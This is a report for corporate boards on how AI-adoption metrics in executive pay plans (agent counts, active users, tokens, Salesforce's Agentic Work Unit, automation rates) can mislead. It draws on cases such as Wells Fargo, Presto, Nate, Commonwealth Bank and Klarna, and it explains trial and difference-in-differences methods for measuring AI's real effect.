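Badawi and Bartlett tested whether high scores reflected real achievement. Companies with an ESG goal later got somewhat better ratings from two of three ESG rating firms. But among companies with such goals, those that met all of them improved no more than the rest, and they had not started with better ratings. Executives were also more likely to have met every ESG goal at companies where the shareholder vote against executive pay was larger, which suggests shareholders were less impressed. Financial goals showed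 no such link. The evidence for weak oversight is far from complete, though, because two other signs of it, the chief executive's voting power and the company's defences against shareholder influence, showed no relationship with meeting the goals. Badawi and Bartlett also concede that the ratings may be poor measures of ESG performance.

Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG goal, 30 missed a safety goal, usually an injury rate that the company must also report to the federal workplace safety agency. Many of the missed diversity goals used hiring data that companies also file with the government. Executives missed more often when someone outside the company had defined the number and reporting a false one carried a penalty. Badawi and Bartlett point to a similar pattern in oil and gas, where Atanasov, Black and Boutchkova found that executives were more likely to achieve targets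 that outsiders could not easily verify. Results also fell exactly on or just above those targets more often than just below them. This clustering disappeared at companies with better governance scores or better whistleblower programmes.

### How Wells Fargo's sales figure reached its board

The American bank Wells Fargo measured its success by how many of its products each household held. Executives called this cross-selling and published the figure for investors. The board had cited strong cross-selling when it explained the pay of Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network. In September 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million because employees had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. It had fired about 5,300 people over five years for such conduct.

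The bank's independent directors hired a law firm to investigate and published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in April 2017. The investigators traced the misconduct to a sales culture and targets that put heavy pressure on branch staff. Managers set goals they knew many branches could not reach. Some regional leaders called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to succeed. As the goals became harder, misconduct rose and customers put money into a smaller share of new accounts. That share recovered when the bank relaxed the goals.

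The cross-selling figure was a poor guide for the board because every false account raised it. Checking whether customers used their accounts would have revealed far more than recounting them, and staff in the branch division had that information.

The investigators found that Tolstedt resisted scrutiny from outside her division and that she and its risk officer kept the number of dismissed employees from the board. Management first told the board's risk committee that sales practices were a notable risk in early 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had reported on them. In October 2015 Tolstedt gave directors a presentation that played down the problem. The board learned of the 5,300 dismissals only from the 2016 settlement.

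Top executives had little need to falsify anything themselves. They applied the pressure, thousands of employees raised the number, and the board couldn't tell from the total how it had grown. This is one extreme case, which investigators examined because it went so badly wrong. It cannot show how often boards receive figures like this.

### What carries over to AI metrics

The profit studies suggest looking at how easily someone can move a number in the last weeks of the year. Earnings per share clustered above targets but sales didn't, probably because a sales shortfall is harder to fix late. Many AI figures are easier to move than either. A manager who is 300 AI agents short of a goal in December can have staff switch on 300 more without anyone having to buy anything. As with the bonus caps Healy studied, an executive who has reached the maximum on an adoption goal gains nothing from another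 rollout this year and may want to save it for the next.

Two of the protections that worked for profit are mostly missing for AI adoption. Goals set relative to other companies discouraged executives from steering profit, but there is no common measure of AI adoption for comparing companies. The finance executives also avoided accounting tricks partly because auditors and regulators might challenge them. An executive who wants a better AI figure has no auditor to worry about, and so may be as tempted to rewrite the definition as to change the business.

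The fraud estimates are a poor guide to AI metrics, because executives can hardly misreport the number of "active AI users" if their company never defined the term. Outsiders would then find few outright lies and many generous interpretations, which no restatement will correct. Executives also gain less by lying about a goal that has little effect on their pay. The ESG goals in Badawi and Bartlett's sample affected about 2.5% of a chief executive's annual pay on average, and executives still met nearly all of them, which suggests that soft targets and lenient judgment explain the high success rate better than deception does.

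Hodgson and Jones point out that a financial target isn't automatically more rigorous than an AI goal, because a committee can adjust profit or exclude awkward items. But directors can compare a profit target with ten years of results to see whether it is demanding. In the first year of an AI goal they have no past results to compare it with, so a target of 60% of staff using AI could be a stretch or a level the company has already reached.

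The ESG record is a rough guide for judging executives' AI claims. If about three-quarters of companies report meeting every ESG goal, a committee can learn little about executives' performance from a report that they met every AI goal. A missed goal would be more informative, since it would at least show that missing was possible.

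## How can counts of AI agents, users and tokens mislead?

Many AI goals in pay plans are activity metrics, which count use or effort. Each counts an event recorded in a computer log, and an executive's staff can often trigger that event at will. To question such a number, directors need to know which event adds to the total and what besides useful work can trigger it, but they don't need to understand the software.

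### AI agents

With current tools, an employee can create an AI agent in minutes by writing instructions in plain language and choosing the data and programs it may use. The agent does no work until someone connects it to live systems, switches it on and gives it tasks. A count of "AI agents deployed" may include agents at any of these stages, even ones that have been created but never used.

| What the company counts | AI agents |
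|---|---|
| Created | 1,200 |
| Switched on | 700 |
| Handled at least one task in the past month | 260 |
| Handled at least 20 tasks a week | 80 |
| Handled at least 20 tasks a week, with results that staff rarely had to redo | 50 |

Management could put any of these in a board paper as the number of AI agents "deployed", and most directors would assume it meant the last one. Staff can easily raise the first two by splitting one invoice-handling agent into five, one for each country, or by leaving abandoned agents running. A company that merges five weak agents into one good one will report a lower number.

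Companies that sell AI agents can start counting even earlier, when a customer signs a contract. Salesforce closed more than 29,000 deals for Agentforce, its product for building and running AI agents, in the 15 months after launch, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). A customer can sign a deal long before it has an AI agent doing any work.

### Licences and active users

Directors can check the number of licences against the supplier's invoice, but the invoice doesn't show whether anyone uses them. Companies therefore prefer to report active users. To produce that figure, someone has to decide which event makes a person active, over what period, and as a share of which group.

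Suppose a company has 10,000 employees and 8,000 licences. In one month, 4,800 people open the AI assistant at least once, and 1,500 use it on most working days. Management can truthfully report that 60% of licence holders are active, or that 15% of employees use AI on most days. If it then cancels 2,000 unused licences, the first figure rises to 80%, although no one uses the assistant more than before. Cancelling unused licences is sensible, so a rise like this needn't involve bad intent.

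Software settings can also inflate user counts. If the assistant opens with the email program, everyone who reads email may count as active. Growth rates don't show how many users there were to begin with. Salesforce (2026) reported in August that the number of people using Slackbot, the assistant in its workplace chat program Slack, had grown by more than 150% in a quarter, but it didn't give the number.

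### Tokens

AI models process text in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppliers usually charge by the token, so a company can check its token count against its bills, but even an exact count may be a poor guide to the work done.

Token counts can overstate how much work AI is doing, partly because chat software typically sends the whole conversation back to the model with every new message. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the first request processes 500, the second 1,000 and the tenth 5,000. Ten exchanges therefore use 27,500 tokens to handle 5,000 tokens of new text. Attaching a long report to a short question also inflates the count, as does an AI agent that gets stuck and keeps retrying.

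Tokens also cost money. When engineers find a way to do the same job with fewer, the company saves money and the count falls. A bonus for token use would therefore reward executives for higher spending, whether or not the company got more work done.

Public token totals are hard to compare even within one company. Salesforce (2025) announced in December that Agentforce had passed 3.2 trillion tokens. The headline of its next quarterly results, *RPO Exceeds $72B, Up 14% Y/Y; $15B OCF* (2026), gave an "all-time" total of 19 trillion but didn't tie it to Agentforce, so much of the sixfold difference may come from counting more products.

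### Salesforce's unit of work

Salesforce thought tokens were a poor measure too. In February 2026 it introduced the Agentic Work Unit (AWU), which it defines as one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent. According to Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit* (2026), a task qualifies when the agent processes a prompt (a message to the model), completes a reasoning chain (the steps the model works through) or, most importantly, invokes a tool (another program the agent uses, such as a customer database).

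These events are much smaller than what most people would call a task. Suppose a customer asks an online shop to change a delivery address. One AI agent reads the message, plans, finds the order, and changes the address. Under a literal reading of the definition, that counts as four units. Another agent reads the message, plans, looks up the customer, the order, the courier and the warehouse, retries the courier's system after an error, and then hands the problem to an employee. That counts as seven units even though the agent hasn't changed the address, because the definition doesn't require it to solve the customer's problem.

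Salesforce still has good arguments for the metric. It says tokens measure "how much an AI talks". A product that improves should complete more tasks per token, so a token count would penalize progress. Mason Morfit, who chairs the compensation committee, argues in the proxy statement that recurring revenue records what customers have contracted to pay, while AWUs record what they do with the product. He considers AWUs among the most important leading indicators of the company's direction. A customer who pays for AI agents but never uses them may well cancel, and AWUs could reveal that risk before the revenue figure does.

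Salesforce's own figures can eventually show whether AWUs predict revenue. So far, AWUs have grown much faster than sales. Quarterly AWUs rose about fourfold, from 771 million in the quarter that ended in January 2026 to 3.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July. Over the same six months, Agentforce's annual recurring revenue less than doubled, from $800 million to just over $1.5 billion, even though the July figure included Slackbot and other products that Salesforce had only just added to the category. Usage may be running ahead of revenue, as a leading indicator should, or each unit may be worth less and less.

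The mix of units matters because a file summary and a settled complaint can each add one unit, though the summary is worth far less. Customer service agents, whose work can at least be compared with the number of cases closed, produced 129 million of the 771 million units in the January quarter. They produced 232 million of 1.6 billion in the next quarter, according to Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?*, so they accounted for only about an eighth of the growth. AI use in Slack grew by 347%, mostly because of Slackbot, which may give employees real help with tasks such as summarizing files.

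### How much pay depends on it

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, the number of performance options Salesforce's executives earned depended entirely on recurring revenue from Agentforce and Data 360, the company's data product. For fiscal 2027, the committee based half of the award on AWUs. *AI Metrics in Practice* (Ervine, 2026), a post for pay advisers, describes Salesforce as "going all in" when the few companies with explicit AI metrics mostly give them modest weights.

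Chief executive Marc Benioff's fiscal 2027 options have an intended value of $16 million. About $8 million of that, or roughly 15% of his target pay for the year, depends on AWUs. The options have value only if the share price rises above $195.38, the price when the committee granted them, and executives must wait up to four years to receive all of them. An executive who inflated the AWU count would receive more options, but they would be worthless if the share price fell. Tying these options to a doubtful metric is therefore safer than tying a cash bonus to it.

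Salesforce has disclosed the weights but not the AWU goal. It promises more detail in its 2027 proxy statement, after the performance year has ended. Companies often withhold goals for competitive reasons, and Salesforce published its fiscal 2026 revenue goals afterwards. Until it does the same for AWUs, outsiders can't tell whether 7 billion units in a quarter is exceptional or what was expected.

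The fiscal 2026 award shows how an acquisition can affect such a metric. The options paid nothing below $1.5 billion of recurring revenue, 100% at $1.7 billion and 200% at $2.0 billion. Salesforce reported $2.9 billion, and the executives earned the maximum. But $1.1 billion of that came from Informatica, a data company that Salesforce finished buying in November 2025, eight months after the committee granted the options. Without Informatica, the figure would have been about $1.8 billion and the payout about 133%, though the published numbers are rounded, so the payout could have been from about 100% to 167%.

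The committee followed the written definition, which covered "current and future" products and took the figure from the company's own earnings release, with no adjustment for acquisitions. The committee may still have been able to remove Informatica, because general equity plans often let committees adjust goals after a large acquisition. Salesforce's annual bonus terms did provide for adjusting financial results for certain acquisitions, but the company doesn't appear to have made a similar adjustment to this figure.

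The extra options may never be worth anything, because their exercise price is $280.62 and the shares closed at $195.38 in March 2026. The committee judged Agentforce and Data 360 adoption exceptional, which allowed it to raise the cash bonuses by up to 25%, but it left them unchanged because shareholder returns were poor that year.

### The recalculated quarter

On 2 December 2026, Salesforce reported 7.2 billion tasks for the quarter that ended in October, compared with a restated 4 billion for an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). The earlier period is almost certainly the second quarter, because the October quarter a year earlier had only about half a billion. In August, Salesforce had reported 3.2 billion for the second quarter.

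| Quarter ended | AWUs as first published | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.77 billion | 57% |
| April 2026 | 1.6 billion | 111% |
| July 2026 | 3.2 billion | 97% |
| October 2026 | 7.2 billion | 80%, against a recalculated 4 billion |

The recalculation raised the count for a past quarter by about 0.8 billion units, or 25%. The new total includes activity from some of the companies Salesforce has bought. These may include Fin, a customer service start-up whose purchase closed during the quarter, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. Salesforce gave no new figure for Agentforce's recurring revenue, so investors couldn't check whether sales had kept pace with the units. Its shares fell more than 10% after hours, but Wheatley attributes the fall to a weak forecast for the next quarter, so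 it is little evidence of what investors think of AWUs.

A changed definition is not evidence of manipulation. A company that buys an AI business has to decide whether to count that business's activity, and leaving it out would soon make the total misleading in another way. Salesforce also gave the comparison that made its growth look smaller. It reported a rise of 80%, but 7.2 billion is 125% more than the 3.2 billion it had published in August.

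Earlier figures had also changed. Salesforce had counted 2.4 billion units in all by the end of January and 1.6 billion in the next quarter, which add up to 4 billion, but it gave the running total as 3.8 billion. It also reported that service agents' units had grown by 66% to 232 million, which implies a starting point of 140 million, although it had published 129 million. Salesforce doesn't explain either difference on the page with the later figures. Both are small, and neither makes the company look better. They suggest that engineers were still adjusting the count, as one would expect in a metric's first year, but half of an award already depended on it.

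The unanswered question for pay is whether the goal moved when the count did. If the committee set a goal in March 2026 for the old count, and then judges the result using the new one, executives earn options for activity the company bought. If newly counted activity made up the same fifth of the October quarter as of the recalculated July quarter, it would account for about 1.4 billion of the 7.2 billion units. To settle the matter, the committee would need to see:

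- the written definition of an AWU on the day it approved the goal, every later version, and the names of the people who proposed and approved each change
- the threshold, target and maximum, and whether anyone recalculated them along with the count
- each quarter of the year under both the old and the new definition, with the difference divided between acquisitions, new products and changed counting rules
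- the clause, if there is one, that lets the committee adjust the goal or the result after an acquisition
- the units divided into prompts, reasoning chains and tool calls, and the number of units used for each customer case that an AI agent resolved
- whether the total includes Salesforce's own staff using its products
- Agentforce's recurring revenue for the same quarters, without the products added to the category in the July quarter

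The company should already have nearly all of this, since its staff needed most of it to produce the recalculated figure. Salesforce's committee is also better equipped than most to read it, because one member, David Kirk, is a former chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia. A committee without such a member could still ask for the third item, a short table of numbers.

### Employees who raise their own score

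Executives who have to raise a usage figure need other people to use AI more. Some companies have set minimum levels of AI use for employees, and some have ranked staff on internal leaderboards by the tokens they use. Employees have responded by "tokenmaxxing", their term for using AI in order to raise their usage scores.

When a company sets a minimum for AI use, an employee who is short at the end of the month only needs enough queries to reach it, which probably helps explain the wasted queries at the medical-device company. A leaderboard has no such stopping point, because employees can overtake the person above them by using more.

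A few employees can badly distort a company's token count. Suppose an employee sets an AI agent to summarize the same folder every hour from six in the evening until eight in the morning, and nobody reads the summaries. If each run uses 200,000 tokens, 14 runs a night over 20 nights use 56 million tokens a month. In a company of 1,000 people, ten employees doing this would use 560 million tokens a month. If the other 990 each used half a million for ordinary work, their total would be 495 million. More than half of the tokens the company counted as AI adoption would then come from ten people's unread summaries, and the supplier's bill would still match the reported total.

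A board can spot this by asking for the median employee's use as well as the total. In the example, the median is half a million tokens a month with or without the ten, while the average is more than twice that.

Usage targets are easiest to defend early in a rollout, and some companies have since dropped theirs. Boards can learn from how usage changes after a target ends. If weekly users fall by half within three months, much of the earlier count probably came from the target. If use holds steady, people were probably using the tools because they helped. A new version of the software or a busy season could also change usage in that period. An executive whose bonus still depends on the count has a reason to keep the target, so the committee may have to suggest dropping it.

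## What does an automation rate leave out?

Idle AI agents and wasted queries don't raise an automation rate, because only finished tasks count towards it. As a fraction, the rate is:

automation rate = (tasks that software completed without a person) / (tasks in the stated set)

Before calculating an automation rate, a company has to decide which tasks to include, when a task is complete, who counts as "a person", and how to count a task that goes wrong later. Managers can usually defend each choice, but together the choices can double the rate.

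### One insurer, five rates

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and reports 70% automation to its board. The same records could support several different figures.

| What the insurer counts | Claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that software settled, out of "eligible" claims | 56,000 of 80,000 | 70% |
| The same claims, out of all claims | 56,000 of 100,000 | 56% |
| Leaving out claims that a person touched | 40,000 of 100,000 | 40% |
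| Also leaving out claims that customers reopened | 34,000 of 100,000 | 34% |
| Also leaving out the number that older software already settled | 12,000 of 100,000 | 12% |

The 20,000 ineligible claims involve injuries, disputes or large sums. Few directors would want software to settle those alone, so excluding them is sensible, but management decides which claims are eligible. Suppose 10,000 of the eligible claims are for storm damage and software settles only 2,000 of them. If management reclassifies storm damage as ineligible, the rate rises from 70% to 77% (54,000 of 70,000), though the claims department works as it did before. Automating more claims can lower the rate. If the insurer let software try the 20,000 excluded claims and software settled 5,000 of them, the reported rate would fall from 70% to 61%, even though the share of all claims that software settles would rise from 56%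 to 61%.

Employees worked on 16,000 of the claims that the insurer called automated. Some only clicked to approve a payment, while others corrected the amount or phoned the customer. Leaving these claims out gives a stricter rate, but an executive whose bonus depended on that rate could raise it by abolishing the approval step. Directors would learn more from how often the reviewers changed something. If reviewers alter one claim in a hundred, the insurer may be paying for unnecessary reviews, but if they alter one in four, the software can't yet complete these claims on its own.

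The number of reopened claims, 6,000 here, depends on how long the insurer waits before counting. A customer who receives too small a payment on 20 December may not complain until February, when the committee may already have approved the bonuses. A rate calculated at year-end therefore makes the last few months look better than they were. The count also omits customers who accept too little and don't complain.

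The older software follows fixed rules, such as paying any windscreen claim under $500 if the customer's premiums are up to date. It settled 22,000 claims a year before the insurer bought any AI. Subtracting those claims leaves 12 percentage points of the automation rate for the AI, provided that the insurer counted them as strictly as it counts claims now and that the older software would have kept settling 22,000 a year.

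Even the strictest rate doesn't measure savings, because some claims take more work than others. If an employee would have spent 20 minutes on each of the 12,000 extra claims, the AI saves 4,000 hours a year, about the work of two or three people. It might save another 4,000 hours on the 16,000 claims that employees still work on, if checking a draft takes 15 minutes less than starting from nothing. None of those claims count towards the strict rate.

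### Presto's off-site workers

The restaurant technology company Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a product that takes drive-through orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the company told investors that Presto Voice completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically at its largest customer and had "non-intervention" rates consistently above 95%. Presto counted an order as automated if no restaurant employee had stepped in, and it did not mention the workers in the Philippines and India who helped with orders.

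Restaurants began using the first version that ran on Presto's own technology in September 2022. Software turned the customer's speech into text, and an off-site worker then read the text and entered every order. In a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders. The high rates at the largest customer came from another company's technology, and Presto had not verified them.

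A restaurant owner might reasonably want Presto's version of the rate, since it shows how often the restaurant's own staff have to stop what they are doing. Investors need to know whether Presto can serve more restaurants without hiring more people, which depends mostly on its off-site workers. An analyst who covered the shares had thought the rate counted only orders that no human had worked on.

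In October 2022 one of Presto's executives warned colleagues against using "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was promoting 95% accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". That August the company still claimed to take more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*. Presto corrected the record between October and December 2023, after it learned that the SEC was investigating. By then it put the average at 85% for restaurants on its own technology, even counting only interventions by restaurant staff.

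The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. In January 2025 it ordered the company to stop breaking the law. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC imposed no civil penalty, taking the company's weak finances into account, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability. The month before the order, a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital had bought Presto's assets. The business continues as Presto Phoenix and still sells Presto Voice, according to Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*.

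### Nate's test purchases

The American start-up Nate offered an app that would buy anything from any online shop with one tap, supposedly by using AI to fill in the checkout pages. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Saniger told one investor the automation rate was above 90% while contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing virtually all orders by hand.

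During due diligence, an employee of the fund asked about the failure rate "today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". The question concerned the orders Nate had actually received, but Saniger's reply, in February 2020, gave success rates for hypothetical customers. He put success at 93% to 97%, excluding failures such as rejected credit cards and out-of-stock items and assuming a user base that represented the entire world. For Nate's target audiences, he said, success was above 99%.

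The fund also tried the app, and the purchase appeared to work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors, so that workers could quickly complete those investors' orders. A director who watches an AI agent settle a claim in a boardroom demonstration is in much the same position as the fund.

*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes an internal dashboard at Nate that displayed automation metrics. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and called the data a trade secret. According to the SEC, an employee confirmed to Saniger in a June 2021 message that the rate was "essentially zero". Prosecutors also say that Nate used hundreds of contractors in a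 call centre in the Philippines. Nate could restrict the dashboard but still had to pay the contractors, so an investor who had asked what it spent on them might have learned more than one who tested the app.

The technology news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI in June 2022, almost three years before prosecutors and the SEC brought their cases in April 2025. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and the account of Nate's secret workforce remains an allegation until a court decides. Both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, with a status conference in the criminal case set for 5 November, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). The firm describes the prosecution as the first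 over AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

### Commonwealth Bank's falling calls

Presto and Nate sold AI, but Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's biggest lender, used it in its own operations, as most companies with adoption goals do. In June 2025 the bank put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. "Completed" needs a definition because a company could log such a call as handled by AI even though the customer then spoke to an employee.

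In July the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported. But members of the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, said that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer phones. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* adds that the bank refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

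In August the bank withdrew the cuts. It told the technology magazine Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and apologised to the staff. The union says management also admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The union had an interest in the outcome, but the bank's own admission supports the main part of the union's account.

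The bot may still have done some of what the bank claimed. If it handles 2,000 calls a week that employees used to answer, but customers make 3,000 more calls, employees have 1,000 more to answer than before, and cutting their jobs is a mistake even though the bot works. Payroll records would have shown the overtime, and a director could have understood them without knowing anything about voice bots.

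The 45 employees could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave with a payment. Later that year, workers took the matter to the board at the bank's annual meeting, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA workers to confront CEO Matt Comyn and board about AI*. *CBA to axe over 100 more jobs in AI push* (Preston, 2026) reported that the bank cut about 300 roles in February 2026 and announced 119 more in April. Automation directly affected only six positions in the April round, according to *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026). A board that treated every job lost in an "AI push" as evidence of automation would greatly overstate what the software had done.

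### Klarna's two-thirds

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and said customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents.

Directors can check some of this with simple arithmetic. Seven hundred people each working 160 hours a month would work 112,000 hours in total, or just under three minutes per conversation. Klarna also said that the time customers needed to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to less than two. The figures can be consistent if employees used to handle several chats at once, or if many of the conversations were very short. A director could reasonably ask which it was, since many one-line exchanges would make two-thirds of the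 chats a much smaller share of the work.

If the assistant keeps the simple questions and passes the difficult ones to employees, the employees' satisfaction scores will suffer. The assistant could then match those scores while giving worse service on comparable questions.

Klarna's automation rate left out the quality of its customer service. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, and Information Age lists it among the companies that rehired staff after replacing them with AI. Siemiatkowski's statement is good evidence that something went wrong, because chief executives have little reason to criticise their own flagship projects, but outsiders cannot tell from it how far quality fell.

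Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. Its measured workload rose over a period in which the chief executive thought service had got worse. A committee that watched only that number would have seen steady progress.

### The share of code that AI writes

Software companies report their own version of an automation rate, the share of code that AI writes. Code is easy to count by line or character, but companies differ in which code they count.

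In June 2024, Google published a figure of 50% for the share of code written with AI. It divided the characters that engineers accepted from an AI autocomplete tool by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed by hand, leaving out pasted text. Four months later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. AI use at Google is unlikely to have halved in that time, so Pichai was probably using a different definition.

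In April 2025 Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that software had written perhaps 20% or 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Repositories can hold many years of old code, so his percentage is a share of much more than new code. "Software" might also include older code generators that use no AI.

Different methods of calculating an automation rate can give very different results. In a hypothetical month, engineers type 20,000 lines of code by hand, accept 10,000 from autocomplete and paste in 10,000 from older programs. AI agents write another 60,000 lines, and the engineers discard half of those and add the rest to the company's product.

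| Method | Lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, out of autocomplete and typing | 10,000 of 30,000 | 33% |
| Everything AI wrote, out of everything anyone wrote or pasted | 70,000 of 100,000 | 70% |
| AI lines the company kept, out of all new lines it kept | 40,000 of 70,000 | 57% |
| Every line in a change that AI helped with, out of all new lines kept | 63,000 of 70,000 | 90% |
| AI lines the company kept, out of the whole product | 40,000 of 2,000,000 | 2% |

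The 90% arises because some coding tools label a whole change as "AI-assisted" even when AI wrote only part of it. If an engineer writes 900 lines and an AI agent adds 100, all 1,000 lines count as AI-assisted. The first method undercounts AI's work because it ignores AI agents. If a company moved its engineers from autocomplete to AI agents, its rate under that method could fall while AI did far more of the work.

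Two companies that both report a 50% automation rate may have little in common, so a committee shouldn't base its target on a competitor's announced rate. A company can compare its own rate from year to year if it keeps the method fixed, though the comparison becomes less useful as the rate approaches 100% and has little room left to rise.

Even with a fixed method, the rate measures how much of the code AI wrote, not whether the company needed that code. An executive whose bonus depends on the rate could raise it by having AI agents write long, repetitive tests. An engineer who spends a week removing 5,000 unnecessary lines by hand makes the product easier to maintain but does not raise the rate and may lower it.

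## How can a board tell whether AI changed the results?

Even an exact automation rate shows only how much work software does. To learn whether AI improved the business, a board has to compare the results with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. If the cost of handling a customer's case falls by 10% in the year after a company introduces AI, the cause might instead be a simpler product range, a new manager or a quiet year.

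A company can estimate what its results would have been without AI by keeping AI out of part of the business for a while or, less reliably, by recording its performance before adopting AI. The executive whose bonus depends on the answer often chooses the comparison, so directors need to know how a comparison can go wrong.

### Letting chance decide who gets AI

The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which the company chooses at random which employees get an AI tool. The two groups should then differ in skill, motivation and workload only by chance, so a large gap in their later results probably comes from the tool.

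*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a controlled trial of an AI customer service agent that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran in August 2024. For two weeks, customer service workers handled all chats themselves as a baseline. For the next 17 days, one group supervised the agent on the chats that suited it, while the other group carried on as before. The trial covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba gave the agent to everyone the day after the trial ended, so the comparison delayed the rollout by less than three weeks. Alibaba also paid workers for a suitable chat whether or not the agent handled it, so they had no financial reason to avoid the agent. A trial this short can't catch slow effects, such as customers who come back two months later with the same problem.

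Companies can also randomly choose which customers encounter the AI. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) randomized whether visitors to 100 websites met an AI sales agent, then compared the two groups' revenue per visitor from May to September 2026. An executive would find it much harder to inflate revenue per visitor than the number of conversations the agent held.

A trial needs enough people to average out luck, and an outcome that someone wrote down beforehand. It can fail in several ways:

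- Employees without the tool may find their own. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers and found that about 41% had used AI chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. A "group without AI" that uses AI makes the company's tool look less useful than it is.
- Managers may compare only the people who used the tool with everyone else. Keen users often differ from their colleagues to begin with, so the fair comparison includes everyone who received the tool, whether or not they opened it.
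- The outcome may rise without any more useful work. Several trials of AI coding tools found increases of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code, saved changes or submitted changes, which AI can multiply by writing longer code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

*Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) argues that randomising whole teams or offices is extraordinarily expensive, so mostly large, wealthy companies do it. It proposes simulating employees with AI instead, to narrow the options before a rollout. The objection is fair for a firm with three offices, but a company that already logs every chat or order, as Alibaba does, can run a trial for little more than the cost of a short delay.

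### Introducing AI in stages

Large companies rarely introduce a new system everywhere at once, so the units that get it later can serve as a comparison for those that get it first. This comparison costs almost nothing if someone plans the rollout order in advance.

The medical-device company with the 200-query quota later cut it to 100 in some branches, at different times. Gong and colleagues used those dates to estimate how the lower quota affected AI use and, for sales staff, sales. Their method accounts for lasting differences between employees, such as job role, and for anything that affected the whole company in a given month, such as a seasonal rise in demand. They also checked that the branches where the quota was cut had been similar to the others in staff and AI use before the change.

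An executive can bias this design by starting with the best-run branches, which would probably have done better than the others anyway. Choosing the order at random prevents this.

An honest analyst can also be misled when branches adopt AI at different times. Suppose branch A gets AI in January and saves 2% in the first year and 5% in the second. Branch B gets it a year later and saves 2%. A's savings grew by 3 points in that second year, so compared with A, B seems to lose a point by adopting AI, although AI helped both. Gong and colleagues warn that standard estimates are sensitive to this problem. Analysts can avoid it by comparing new users only with branches that don't have AI yet, but this becomes impossible once the last branch has started.

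### A 10% fall against a 7% fall

Suppose a company runs 20 customer service centres and gives AI to ten of them.

| | Cost per case before | Cost per case after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten centres with AI | $20.00 | $18.00 | −10% |
| Ten centres without AI | $20.00 | $18.60 | −7% |
| Difference | | −$0.60 | −3 points |

Costs fell by 10% at the centres where management introduced AI and by 7% at the others, so AI probably accounts for only about 3 points of the fall, though management can truthfully report the 10%. If the centres with AI handle a million cases a year, the full fall saves $2 million, of which about $600,000 is probably due to AI. If the AI costs $400,000 a year and management left that out of the cost per case, the company's net gain from AI is about $200,000.

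Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Directors can partly check this by asking for figures from earlier years. If the AI centres had already been cutting costs 2 points a year faster than the others, only about 1 point is left to attribute to AI.

Much of the difference between the averages may also be luck. Suppose the yearly change in cost typically varies by about 5 points from centre to centre for reasons unrelated to AI. With ten centres in each group, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance. With 50 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. A board that sees the result for every centre, not just the two averages, can judge by eye whether the difference could be chance.

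Percentages and dollars can lead to different conclusions when the groups start at different levels. If the centres without AI had started at $30 a case, a 7% fall would have saved them $2.10, more than the $2.00 saved with AI. Management should commit to one measure before the results arrive.

The centres can also affect each other. If those with AI start taking the simple cases and send the hard ones elsewhere, their costs fall and the other centres' costs rise. The table would then show a gain even if the company as a whole saved nothing.

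### Fixing the baseline before launch

A company with one call centre can compare it only with its own past. This comparison is weaker because anything else that changed in the same year could also have affected the results. It is still useful when the effect is large and sudden.

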